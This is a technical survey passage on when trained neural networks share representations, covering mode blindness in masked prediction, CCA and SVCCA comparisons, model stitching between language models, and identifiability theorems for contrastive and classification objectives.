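In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) studied when near-optimal performance on masked prediction, BERT's task of filling in missing words, implies that a model has recovered the joint distribution, the probability of every complete sequence. This question concerns the distribution of the data, not the representation. The linear identifiability theorem still applies to BERT-style models, but their predictions may contain almost no information about some large-scale properties of the data.

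Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, and a model reproduces each kind perfectly but treats the corpus as three-quarters code. By Bayes' rule, this error multiplies the model's odds of code by three in every context. With no visible words, the model gives code a probability of 0.75 when the right value is 0.5. If the visible words make the true odds of code a million to one, the model's odds are three million to one, and the error hardly affects its predictions of the hidden words. Cai and Shi call this failure "mode blindness", where a mode is one of the separate kinds of data.

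They explain this by dividing the error into two parts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is about 0.144 between the true half-and-half mixture and the model's mixture. It equals the error in the distribution of the visible words plus the error in predicting the hidden words from them. The training loss includes only the error on the hidden words. As the visible words reveal more about the kind of text, more of the 0.144 moves into the error on the visible words, which the loss omits. If every training example leaves enough words visible to make the kind of text clear, the penalty remaining in the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words.

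Cai and Shi tested this in a synthetic mixture with 63 positions per sequence, varying only the proportions of the two modes. They predicted that with a masking scheme that always left many positions visible, gradient descent would need about 1.1 billion steps to halve an error in the proportions. None of their runs did so within 100,000 steps. When they changed the scheme so that one example in ten left a single position visible, gradient descent on the exact expected loss halved the error in 776 steps, close to the predicted 770, and the median run with random samples took 900. These runs started with each mode's internal distribution already correct, so they isolate the effect of masking but don't measure how large the error is in a trained language model.

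Hiding every word in a training example with positive probability gives a stronger guarantee. A small excess loss then implies a small error in the joint distribution, whatever the data. Cai and Shi prove that no other masking scheme gives this guarantee for all distributions. The result requires the loss to score all hidden words jointly. BERT's loss scores each hidden word separately, so hiding every word would test only how often each word occurs at each position.

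Next-token prediction differs here because its loss also includes predictions at the start of a sequence, where there is little or no context. If the model predicts every token, including the first, its summed loss is the loss on the whole sequence. Treating the corpus as three-quarters code would then raise the loss by the full 0.144 per sequence. Over a sequence of 2,048 tokens this is only about 0.00007 per token, so the objective determines the proportions but gives a weak signal for learning them.

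## How linearly related are the representations of trained models?

Separate training runs do not end with exactly the same predictions, so researchers have to measure how similar their representations are. They record two models' vectors for the same inputs, fit a linear map from one set to the other, and measure the error. The map fits closely for small networks that meet the theorem's conditions. For language models, it captures much of the relation but leaves a clear error.

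Most of the early evidence is about final embeddings, whereas most interpretability research is about middle layers. A theorem by Nelson and colleagues covers middle layers, but its assumptions are strong and hard to check.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the embeddings f(x) and f′(x) of two models after subtracting each model's mean. It finds weight vectors c and d that maximize the correlation between c·f(x) and d·f′(x) across the inputs. It then repeats this search, requiring each new pair of linear combinations to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it runs out of dimensions. The score is the mean of all these correlations.

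If f′ = Af, every correlation is 1, because setting d = A⁻ᵀc gives d·f′(x) = c·f(x) for any c. In the earlier example, the second model's coordinates were u′ = 2u + v and v′ = v. If u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, u′ has a correlation of only 0.89 with u, but the combination 0.5u′ − 0.5v′ equals u. CCA finds such combinations, so the score does not depend on which invertible matrix relates the models.

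CCA also finds correlations that arise by chance. If two models have unrelated Gaussian embeddings of width M and we compare them on n inputs, the average squared correlation is M/(n − 1) instead of zero. With 768 dimensions and 2,000 inputs this is 0.38, so a typical correlation between the unrelated embeddings is about 0.6. With 768 inputs or fewer, every correlation is 1.

Roeder and colleagues note that this problem is worse in deep networks, because most of the variation in a representation tends to lie in a few directions and the rest are mostly noise. CCA in effect rescales all directions to the same variance, so the noisy ones count as much as the others and give the method more freedom to fit chance patterns. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) deals with this by first applying principal component analysis to each representation, then running CCA on only the k directions with the most variance.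 In the example above, keeping 16 directions lowers the average squared chance correlation from 0.38 to 0.008.

SVCCA can miss an exact linear relation because it discards low-variance directions before applying CCA. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and a second model divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. The two models are linearly equivalent, and CCA gives a score of 1. But SVCCA with k = 1 keeps the first coordinate in one model and the second coordinate in the other, so it gives a score of 0. A low SVCCA score is therefore weak evidence against a linear relation.

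### From small networks to GPT-2

In their simplest demonstration, Roeder and colleagues trained a small language model twice on a corpus of about a billion words. Its embeddings had only two dimensions, so the researchers could plot them. The two plots looked different, but a single matrix, fitted by linear regression, mapped one set of points onto the other.

They then built a classification task that met all the theorem's conditions. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided them radially into 18 classes, and trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings to predict the class. They used this network to label data for two new networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. The new networks could therefore reproduce the true label distribution exactly, and the 18 classes far exceeded the three required for two-dimensional embeddings. Mean CCA between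 the two new networks rose to its maximum within about 4,000 training steps. After applying the best linear maps, a plot of one network's first coordinate against the other's was nearly a straight line.

Contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was a harder test. The model saw a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick the matching bottom patch from distractors in the same training batch. Both networks had three layers. Mean CCA between independently trained models rose during training. It was also higher with more training data and with more hidden units, which Roeder and colleagues increased from 64 towards 8,192. The output stayed at 64 dimensions throughout, so the increase with model size can't come from CCA having more dimensions to fit.

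The theorem would explain these trends if extra data and capacity also brought the models' predictions closer together. Roeder and colleagues did not report how much the predictions differed, so the experiment doesn't directly show that models with similar predictions have similar representations.

Their largest comparison used the four published versions of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and took the vector at every token position from the last hidden layer and three earlier ones. They applied SVCCA to every pair of models, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 components, and averaged the results. The last layer was much more correlated across models than the earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees a linear relation only for the last layer.

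But the exact theorem does not cover this comparison, because the four models have different widths, from 768 to 1,600. Extended linear equivalence allows different widths, but it concerns only the directions that affect the predictions. SVCCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the same. The GPT-2 result shows that the models share much linear structure, especially in the last layer, but it does not test the theorem.

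### Fitting a map between final embeddings

Nelson and colleagues tested pairs of models that come closer to the theorem's premises. The two models in each pair had the same type of architecture, loss and training data, but were trained independently. For each pair, they fitted three kinds of map. The most restricted could only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The second, a rigid map, could rotate, reflect and shift the vectors, and in this study could also rescale them all by one factor. The third could be any linear map. They also tried ICA to reduce the remaining ambiguity. The table gives the average distance between a mapped vector and its target, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors in the representation.

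| Pair of models | Layer | Reorder and flip | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia language models, 160 million parameters | Last before the output layer | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | Last before the output layer | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | Encoder output | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | Encoder output | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |

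A masked autoencoder is a network that reconstructs the hidden parts of its input. Its encoder output passes through a nonlinear decoder, so the last two rows are relevant to the theorem about middle layers.

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the Pythia pair excellent, but an error of 0.131 is hard to judge without a baseline. If all the vectors were equally far from their mean, a map that always returned the mean would have an error of at least 0.5. By that standard, the linear map explains most of the relation. But a few outlying vectors would increase the largest distance and so make every error in the row look smaller. Nelson and colleagues also measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps.

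The rigid map does almost as well as the unrestricted one for Pythia, with an error of 0.150 against 0.131. The theorem does not imply this, since it permits any invertible matrix. An unrestricted 768 × 768 matrix has about 590,000 free entries, twice as many as a rotation, so overfitting may explain part of the small gap. The representations from the two runs seem to have roughly the same distances and angles, probably because the runs used the same training procedure.

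Work on aligning the representations of different languages provides similar evidence. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) notes that orthogonal maps, which preserve lengths and angles, usually give more stable and accurate alignments than unrestricted linear maps, and takes this as a sign of similar global geometry. However, a restricted map also overfits less when data are scarce, so the advantage alone doesn't show that the true relation is orthogonal.

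Linear maps also work between different architectures. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted unrestricted linear maps between the final layers of five models, including Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of a transformer's attention mechanism. To test each map, the paper used it to move a vector from one model into another model's space, then checked whether the nearest of 32 candidates came from the same input. Accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 over the 20 ordered pairs of models, compared with 0.03 by chance. The best map was between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2.

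These maps had up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries but were each fitted to only 128 training examples, so infinitely many matrices fit the training data perfectly. The usual least-squares solution is the smallest of these, and it ignores any part of a vector outside the span of the training vectors. The experiment therefore shows that the models share enough linear structure to tell 32 inputs apart, but it can't show that a single matrix relates the two entire spaces.

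A stricter test is to feed the mapped vectors into the second model's unchanged output layer. If f′ = Af exactly, that layer will turn Af(x) into the second model's own probabilities. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, ran this test on independently trained models, fitting affine maps (linear maps plus a fixed shift) between their final hidden states. A classifier built for the target model largely kept its decisions and confidence levels on mapped vectors. Text generation worked only for some pairs of models, and Gorbett and Jana stress that the ability is "far from universal". Generation is a harder test because each wrongly chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one.

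All these studies fitted linear or affine maps. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) explains that researchers avoid more flexible maps because a nonlinear one could bend each region of a space separately and so force incompatible representations to align. This is a good reason not to rely on a nonlinear map alone, but a linear fit can't show whether its remaining error is noise or a systematic nonlinear relation. One could find out by fitting both kinds of map to the same data and comparing their errors on new inputs. Neither Roeder and colleagues nor Nelson and colleagues made this comparison.

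### Comparing distances without a map

Some studies compare the distances between inputs within each model, without fitting a map. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) did this for ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. For every pair of contexts, Picozzi computed the distance between each model's next-token distributions, using the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. He then scored how well the order of the pairs, from closest to furthest apart, matched between models, with 1 meaning the same order.

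Mean agreement was 0.88 for the output distributions, 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations, and 0.61 for the last layer. This gap is consistent with linear identifiability. If two models made identical predictions, their output distances would be identical, but the matrix relating their embeddings could still stretch some directions and change the order of the distances between embeddings. Picozzi confirmed this by randomly stretching the activations and compensating elsewhere so that the predictions stayed the same. Agreement between activations fell steadily, while agreement between outputs did not change.

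Picozzi also found that models can rank the contexts similarly even when their predictions for individual contexts differ. For pairs with the same tokenizer, he measured the distance between the square roots of the two models' probabilities, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1.41. The median distance ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 across pairs. Still, much of the information used by a linear probe, a simple classifier on a model's representation, carries over between models. He trained a probe to sort inputs into eight semantic categories, and its accuracy was 0.66 when applied to other models, compared with 0.72 when trained and tested on the same model and 0.125 by chance.

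Agreement is much weaker between models of text and models of images. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, used a benchmark of 1,024 paired images and texts. For each pair, it finds the image's ten nearest neighbours in one model and the text's ten nearest neighbours in the other, then counts how many the two lists share. Again, this requires no fitted map. Of the language models they compared with the image model DINOv2, Qwen2.5-72B scored highest at 0.154, which means the lists shared about 1.5 of their ten neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01.

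A much smaller text encoder, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184. It was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, in this case two descriptions of the same scene, while keeping its vectors spread out. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in an idealised setting, separately trained JEPAs of this kind learn the same embedding up to a rotation. The proof assumes whitened embeddings, which have uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance. Whitening alone rules out stretching, because if an embedding f and a linear transformation of it, Af, are both whitened, then AAᵀ is the identity matrix and A is orthogonal.

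In a separate demonstration, they did fit a map with orthonormal rows, the counterpart of a rotation for spaces of different widths. It connected unmodified image encoders to a language model fine-tuned only on text. The combined system's image captions scored 0.838 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, even though only the map was fitted to image–caption pairs.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction aligns less well with vision because its two "views", a passage and its continuation, share the author's choice of words as well as the subject. Nothing in an image corresponds to the choice of words. On the same corpus, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the alignment that next-token prediction reached with 900 million. So how well text and image models align depends heavily on the training task. The linear identifiability theorem can't explain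 this kind of alignment, because an image model and a language model do not predict the same outputs from the same inputs.

### Stitching middle layers together

Interpretability researchers mostly work on the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested how well an affine map relates the residual streams of two models at intermediate depth. They ran the first part of one model, applied the map to the resulting vectors, and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the output. If the second model can still predict the next token, the mapped vectors contain the information in a form that its later layers can use.

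Each pair contained two models of different sizes from the same family. For a fixed layer of the smaller model, Chen and colleagues used SVCCA to choose the most similar layer of the larger one. They then trained a map in each direction to minimise the squared distance to the target activations, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

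| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | First part from the smaller, rest from the larger | First part from the larger, rest from the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the maps clearly carry most of the useful information. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and limited by the weaker model. This description fits GPT-2 best, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives a loss only 0.01 higher than the small model's own. It fits Gemma less well, because starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model gives a loss 0.76 higher than the 2B model's own, which roughly halves the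 typical probability of the correct token. A better affine map may exist, since Chen and colleagues trained theirs to match activations instead of minimising the prediction loss.

They also mapped activations from one model to the other and back, then ran the rest of the original model on the result. Mapping from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the loss by less than 1 per cent in all three pairs. A map into a wider space can preserve everything even if it is unrelated to the wider model's own representation, so this result doesn't show that the models are similar. Mapping from the larger model to the smaller and back is more informative, because the activations have to pass through a narrower space. This raised the loss by 1.4 per cent for GPT-2, 4.7 per cent for Pythia and 13 per cent for Gemma. Most of what the larger models use at these layers therefore fits into a space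 as narrow as the smaller model's.

The same maps can transfer individual features between models. Chen and colleagues transferred a sparse autoencoder from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Without further training, the transferred autoencoder left between 21 and 42 per cent of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. It did better than a random dictionary but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the transferred dictionary can only describe directions that the map from the narrower model reaches.

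Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia 160M as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors were meant to switch the language of Gemma's answers, and they worked as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages but had almost no effect for others. A map with a low average error can therefore still lose particular features.

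### When middle layers have to agree

The linear identifiability theorem applies only to the final embedding, because middle layers affect the predictions nonlinearly. To cover the middle layers, Nelson and colleagues assume that the later layers barely distort distances.

Let m(x) be the vector at a middle layer, and let q be the function that the later layers compute, so that q(m(x)) is the output. The function q is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if, for any two nearby vectors z and z′,

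‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖q(z) − q(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖

When L = 0, q preserves small distances exactly. When L = 1, it can double them or halve them.

Now take two optimal models with the same outputs, so that q(m(x)) = q′(m′(x)). If q′ never sends two different vectors to the same output, we can undo it and write

m′(x) = T(m(x)), where T first applies q and then the inverse of q′

Each of the two steps changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Nelson and colleagues assume that the middle-layer vectors fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding up short segments of these lines extends the bound to large distances. If the region has diameter Δ, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ.

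An existing theorem of geometry says that a map which nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly. The maps that preserve distances exactly are the rigid ones, made up of rotations, reflections and shifts. So there is a rigid map R such that, for all inputs,

‖m′(x) − R(m(x))‖ ≤ c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where c_D depends only on the number of dimensions D. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the two middle layers agree up to a rigid map.

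The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. The factor √(2L + L²) is 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 1.7 at L = 1. If the later layers changed small distances by up to 10 per cent in either direction, L would be about 0.11 and the factor 0.48. This factor is multiplied by the constant c_D, which is about 18.8 in three dimensions and grows with D. At L = 0.01 in three dimensions, the theorem therefore allows an error of 2.7 diameters. This bound is uninformative, because shifting one set of vectors onto the other leaves every vector within about two diameters of its target. For the bound to fall below one diameter in three dimensions, L would have to be less than about 0.0014.

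The theorem identifies low distortion as a property that pushes middle layers towards agreement, but it gives no useful bound on the error for language models, whose representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to language models by taking the final embedding as the output of the later layers. But the argument above requires equal outputs, and a model's predictions determine its final embedding only up to an invertible linear map. For example, suppose the later layers do nothing, so the middle layer is the final embedding and L = 0. Two models with the same predictions can then have m′ = Am, where the matrix A stretches some directions, so no rigid map relates m and m′.

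A weaker conclusion still holds if q and q′ are both nearly rigid and the final embeddings satisfy f′ = Af. In that case, T is approximately a rigid map, followed by A, followed by another rigid map. The middle layers therefore agree up to an approximately affine map, the kind Chen and colleagues fitted.

Other assumptions are also idealisations for transformers. The final embedding at one position depends, through attention, on the middle-layer vectors at all earlier positions, so m(x) would have to include the whole sequence of vectors, which makes D much larger. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so their vectors form separate points instead of filling a convex region. GPT-style models normalise the vector just before the output layer, which discards its length, so the later layers can map different vectors to the same output.

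### Testing the distortion condition

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to check. The theorem needs a bound on distortion that holds everywhere, but an experiment can only measure distortion at sampled points and in sampled directions. They argue that the condition is plausible because weight decay, normalisation and residual connections tend to keep networks close to "dynamical isometry", a state in which each layer roughly preserves the size of small changes. However, "close" is too vague a standard here, because a 10 per cent distortion already makes the bound uninformative.

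They first tested the theorem in a setting where they could control the distortion. They trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits. The compressed representation had two dimensions. The decoder's linear layers preserved lengths, so only its activation functions could distort distances. These functions multiplied negative values by a number α between 0 and 1 and left positive values unchanged. At α = 1 the whole network is linear, and smaller values of α permit more distortion.

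Nelson and colleagues excluded 11 of their 60 runs for poor reconstruction. In the other 49, the two representations came closer to a rigid relation as the measured distortion fell, and a curve of roughly the predicted shape fitted the results. The more linear autoencoders reconstructed the digits less well but agreed with each other more closely, so the agreement did not depend on accurate reconstruction. These results support the direction of the effect but don't test the size of the bound, because Nelson and colleagues fitted the curve's scale to the data and used the average distortion where the theorem requires the maximum.

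Among the pretrained models, only the masked autoencoders test the theorem on a layer followed by nonlinear layers. The best rigid map between them left errors of 0.109 and 0.104, which Nelson and colleagues count as the rigid alignment their theory predicts. But an unrestricted linear map reduced the errors to 0.036 and 0.048. Some of this improvement may be overfitting, because these errors are in-sample too. If the rest is real, the two encoders differ mainly by a linear stretch, which would require their decoders to distort distances noticeably.

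## When do contrastive objectives recover the factors that generated the data?

A structural result relates a representation to the hidden factors behind the data, so it requires assumptions about how the data arose. The theorems in this section assume that an unknown function φ maps hidden factors z to each observation x = φ(z), and that different factors always give different observations. The encoder f receives only x. The theorems describe the composite map h(z) = f(φ(z)) from the true factors to the learned embedding, when f minimises its loss exactly.

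Most of the proofs in effect apply the linear identifiability theorem, treating the process that generated the data as one of the two models. The assumptions about the factors imply that the correct answer to the training task has the softmax form, with z or some fixed function of z in place of the embedding.

### Guessing the time segment

Time-contrastive learning (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) trains a network to predict which segment of a recording each data point came from.

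The hidden sources s₁, …, sₙ are independent, and their distributions change from segment to segment. In the simplest version, source i has the following log-density in segment k:

log p_k(s_i) = λ_i(k) q(s_i) − log Z(λ_i(k))

Here q is a fixed function, λ_i(k) is a number that depends on the segment, and Z is a normaliser. If q(s) = −s²/2, each source is Gaussian and λ_i(k) is the inverse of its variance. This could describe speakers who are louder in some segments than in others.

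If the segments have equal length, Bayes' rule says that the log-odds of segment k against segment 1 are log p_k(x) − log p₁(x). Changing variables from x to s multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. This leaves

log [p(k|x) / p(1|x)] = Σ_i (λ_i(k) − λ_i(1)) q(s_i) + a constant for segment k

The right-hand side is linear in the vector q(s) = (q(s₁), …, q(sₙ)), so the true segment probabilities come from a softmax predictor with the embedding q(s). If the differences λ(k) − λ(1) span all n dimensions, an optimal classifier with n features satisfies

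q(s) = A f(x) + d

for some invertible matrix A and fixed vector d.

For example, suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in segment 1. The first source's variance rises to 4 only in segment 2, and the second's only in segment 3. The log-odds of segment 2 against segment 1 are 0.375s₁² − 0.69, and those of segment 3 against segment 1 are 0.375s₂² − 0.69. To classify the segments as accurately as possible, the network has to compute both squares, however φ mixed the sources. If the two variances always rose and fell together, the log-odds would depend only on s₁² + s₂², which doesn't determine the individual squares. A source whose distribution never changed would not affect the log-odds, so a network with fewer features than sources can recover just the sources that change, as Hyvärinen and Morioka point out.

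Linear ICA can then determine A, up to the order, scale and sign of the components, because the q(s_i) are independent within a segment and, since q has an upper limit, non-Gaussian. The recovered components are still q(s_i), and q may hide the sign of a source, as squaring does. In theory the sign can also be recovered, because the observations with s_i = 0 divide the data space into two halves, since φ is invertible and smooth. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this step may be very hard to implement.

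### Other kinds of side information

Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced the segment number with any observed variable u that makes the sources independent once its value is known:

log p(s|u) = Σ_i q_i(s_i, u)

One example of u is a second, randomly perturbed view of the same thing (*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, 2022). The network is trained to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs (x, u*), where u* is drawn independently from the distribution of u (*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, 2019). With equal numbers of real and fake pairs, the correct log-odds that a pair is real are log p(s|u) − log p(s). The network has to express these log-odds as a sum Σ_i ψ_i(f_i(x), u), where each term uses only one coordinate of the embedding.

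This restriction gives a stronger result than linear recovery. Comparing the log-odds at u with those at a reference value u₀ removes log p(s):

Σ_i [ψ_i(f_i, u) − ψ_i(f_i, u₀)] = Σ_i [q_i(s_i, u) − q_i(s_i, u₀)]

We now treat the sources as functions of the embedding and differentiate with respect to two different coordinates, f_j and f_k. The left-hand side becomes zero because no term contains both coordinates. On the right, each source contributes two unknowns, ∂²s_i/∂f_j∂f_k and the product (∂s_i/∂f_j)(∂s_i/∂f_k). Their coefficients are the changes in the first and second derivatives of q_i between u₀ and u. Each value of u therefore gives one linear equation in 2n unknowns. The theorem assumes that 2n values of u besides u₀ give linearly independent equations, so all the unknowns are zero. No source can then depend on two coordinates, and each coordinate of the embedding is an invertible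 function of a single source.

The time-contrastive example above doesn't satisfy this condition. With a single function q, the changes in both derivatives are proportional to the change in λ_i, so at most n of the equations are independent. This is why time-contrastive learning needs linear ICA as a second step. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports that Khemakhem and colleagues extended this line of work to energy-based models in 2020. These models give each input an unnormalised score instead of a probability.

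### InfoNCE and factors on a sphere

Contrastive learning on images usually works without labels or segments. A training pair consists of an image x and a partner x′, often two altered copies of one photograph, and the distractors x₁, …, x_M are random images. The InfoNCE loss is the average over such draws of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x)·f(x_i)/τ) ) ]

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences between dot products affect the loss, and practitioners usually scale all embeddings to the same length.

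Zimmermann and colleagues asked what the factors would have to be like for this loss to recover them. They assume that the factors are uniform on the unit sphere in N dimensions, and that the partner's factors z′ have the density

p(z′|z) = exp(κ z·z′) / C

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. A larger κ puts partners closer together. The density depends only on the angle between z and z′, so partners are equally likely to differ in any direction. The embeddings also have N coordinates, and the number of distractors M goes to infinity.

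As M grows, the sum over distractors approaches M times its average value, and the partner's own term in the denominator becomes negligible. After subtracting log M, the loss tends to

−E[h(z)·h(z′)]/τ + E_z log E_z″[exp(h(z)·h(z″)/τ)]

where z″ stands for the factors of a random distractor. The first term is low when partners have similar embeddings, and the second is low when embeddings spread out. Since z″ is uniform, the inner average is an integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's area. We can therefore define a conditional density

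q_h(z′|z) = exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) / C_h(z)

and, apart from a constant, the loss is the average of −log q_h(z′|z) over true pairs. This is a cross-entropy, so it reaches its minimum exactly when q_h equals p. An encoder with h(z) = √(τκ) z attains this minimum, so every optimal encoder satisfies

h(z)·h(z′)/τ − log C_h(z) = κ z·z′ − log C

Zimmermann and colleagues let the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius √(τκ), which a learned rescaling can provide. Setting z′ = z then turns the equation into κ − log C_h(z) = κ − log C, so the two normalisers are equal. What remains is

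h(z)·h(z′) = τκ z·z′

The encoder therefore preserves all dot products, up to a constant factor. To see why this makes it linear, let e₁, …, e_N be the coordinate axes of the factor space and let b_i = h(e_i)/√(τκ). The vectors b_i are perpendicular and have length 1, because the e_i do. For any z, the component of h(z)/√(τκ) along b_i is e_i·z, which is the i-th factor. Hence

h(z) = √(τκ) Q z, where Q has the columns b₁, …, b_N

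As in N-pair metric learning, Q is orthogonal because one network computes both vectors in the dot product. The encoder therefore recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version for factors that fill a convex region such as a box. Here the loss compares embeddings by a distance instead of a dot product, and this must be the same kind of distance as in the true distribution of partners. If that distance is Euclidean, the recovered factors may still be rotated. But if it is, for example, the sum of the absolute differences in each factor, the encoder recovers the individual factors up to order, sign and scale. In two dimensions, the points at distance 1 from the origin under this sum form a diamond with its corners on the axes. A linear map that preserves this distance must send corners to corners, so it sends each axis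 to an axis.

### How well contrastive learning recovers known factors

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem by drawing ten factors, passing them through a random invertible network, and training an encoder on the output. They then fitted a linear regression from the embeddings to the true factors and reported R², the share of the factors' variance that the regression explains. When every assumption held, R² was 99.4 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the raw observations and 99.7 per cent for an encoder trained on the true factors.

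Breaking the assumptions usually made little difference. Recovery still reached up to 99.9 per cent when partners had the wrong distribution, and was between 98.1 and 99.0 per cent when the factors weren't uniform. It dropped sharply only when the factors as a whole were more tightly concentrated than the partners around a given point, which makes partners hard to tell from random distractors. The assumptions are therefore sufficient but far from necessary, at least for smooth artificial data in which pairs vary all the factors.

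The next test used 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 computer-generated images of a coloured object under a spotlight. Ten known factors set the object's position and rotation, the colours, and the position of the light. The table gives R² on new images.

| How partners differ | Space of the embeddings | R² (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes to the factors | Box (assumptions met) | 96.7 |
| Laplace changes to the factors | Box | 96.9 |
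| Gaussian changes to the factors | Unbounded | 96.4 |
| Gaussian changes to the factors | Sphere | 65.7 |
| Standard image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5 |

The last row is closest to practice, with embeddings of fixed length and ordinary augmentations (random alterations of the image itself). The variance in the factors that a linear map can recover falls to less than half, although raw pixels give only 5 per cent. Much of the loss comes from forcing factors that fill a box onto a sphere, which alone reduces R² to 65.7 per cent. The augmentations account for the other 20 points. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger mismatch between the augmentations and the assumed distribution. Their conclusion that recovery survives severe violations of the assumptions therefore fits the artificial data much better than the standard training recipe.

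A high R² also doesn't mean that single coordinates match single factors. With Gaussian changes and unbounded embeddings, the average correlation between matched coordinates and factors was only 54.9 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent when the embeddings were confined to a box. Without bounds, the objective doesn't favour one rotation of the embeddings over another. The shape of the box seems to fix the axes even with a Euclidean distance, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

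The choice of distance matters more on real video. Zimmermann and colleagues trained encoders on the outlines of pedestrians, using nearby frames as positive pairs. Most factors barely change between such frames and a few change a lot, so a Laplace distribution describes the changes better than a Gaussian. For frames 0.05 seconds apart and unbounded embeddings, the correlation with individual factors was 77 per cent with the Laplace loss and 58 per cent with the Gaussian loss.

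### Ordinary classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a comparable result for classifiers. They give every class c a fixed vector v_c on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Nature picks a class, with equal probability for each, and then draws the factors z from a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the class given the factors is

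p(c|z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ_c′ exp(κ v_c′·z)

This is a softmax predictor with embedding z and unembeddings κv_c. A classifier of width d that minimises the cross-entropy loss reproduces these probabilities. If the differences between class vectors span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes, the classifier's embedding is an invertible linear map of z. Reizinger and colleagues prove this directly, but it also follows from the linear identifiability theorem if we assume their model of the data.

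They regard the equal class frequencies as a limitation, but it is easy to fix. Unequal frequencies only add a constant to each class's score, which an output bias can supply. The embedding is then an invertible linear map of z plus a fixed shift. The proof depends instead on the log-ratio of any two class densities being linear in the factors, apart from a constant.

Their other theorem is about instance discrimination, in which every training example is its own class. The network receives an altered copy of an example and must identify the original. In their model, the factors of an altered copy depend only on the example's hidden class. For two examples i and j of the same class, the log-ratio of their probabilities is therefore zero for every z, so (g(i) − g(j))·h(z) = 0. Since the vectors h(z) span the space, g(i) = g(j). All examples of a class thus share one unembedding at the optimum,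 and the problem reduces to classification with the hidden classes as labels. If the embeddings must also have unit length, the linear map is a rotation or reflection.

The assumption about altered copies is the weak point. It implies that a cropped or recoloured photograph of a dog differs from the original as much as a photograph of another dog does. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic.

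They tested supervised classification on 1,000 artificial samples that followed their model. The table shows how well a linear map recovered the factors.

| Number of factors | Number of classes | Distribution around each class vector | R² (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2 |
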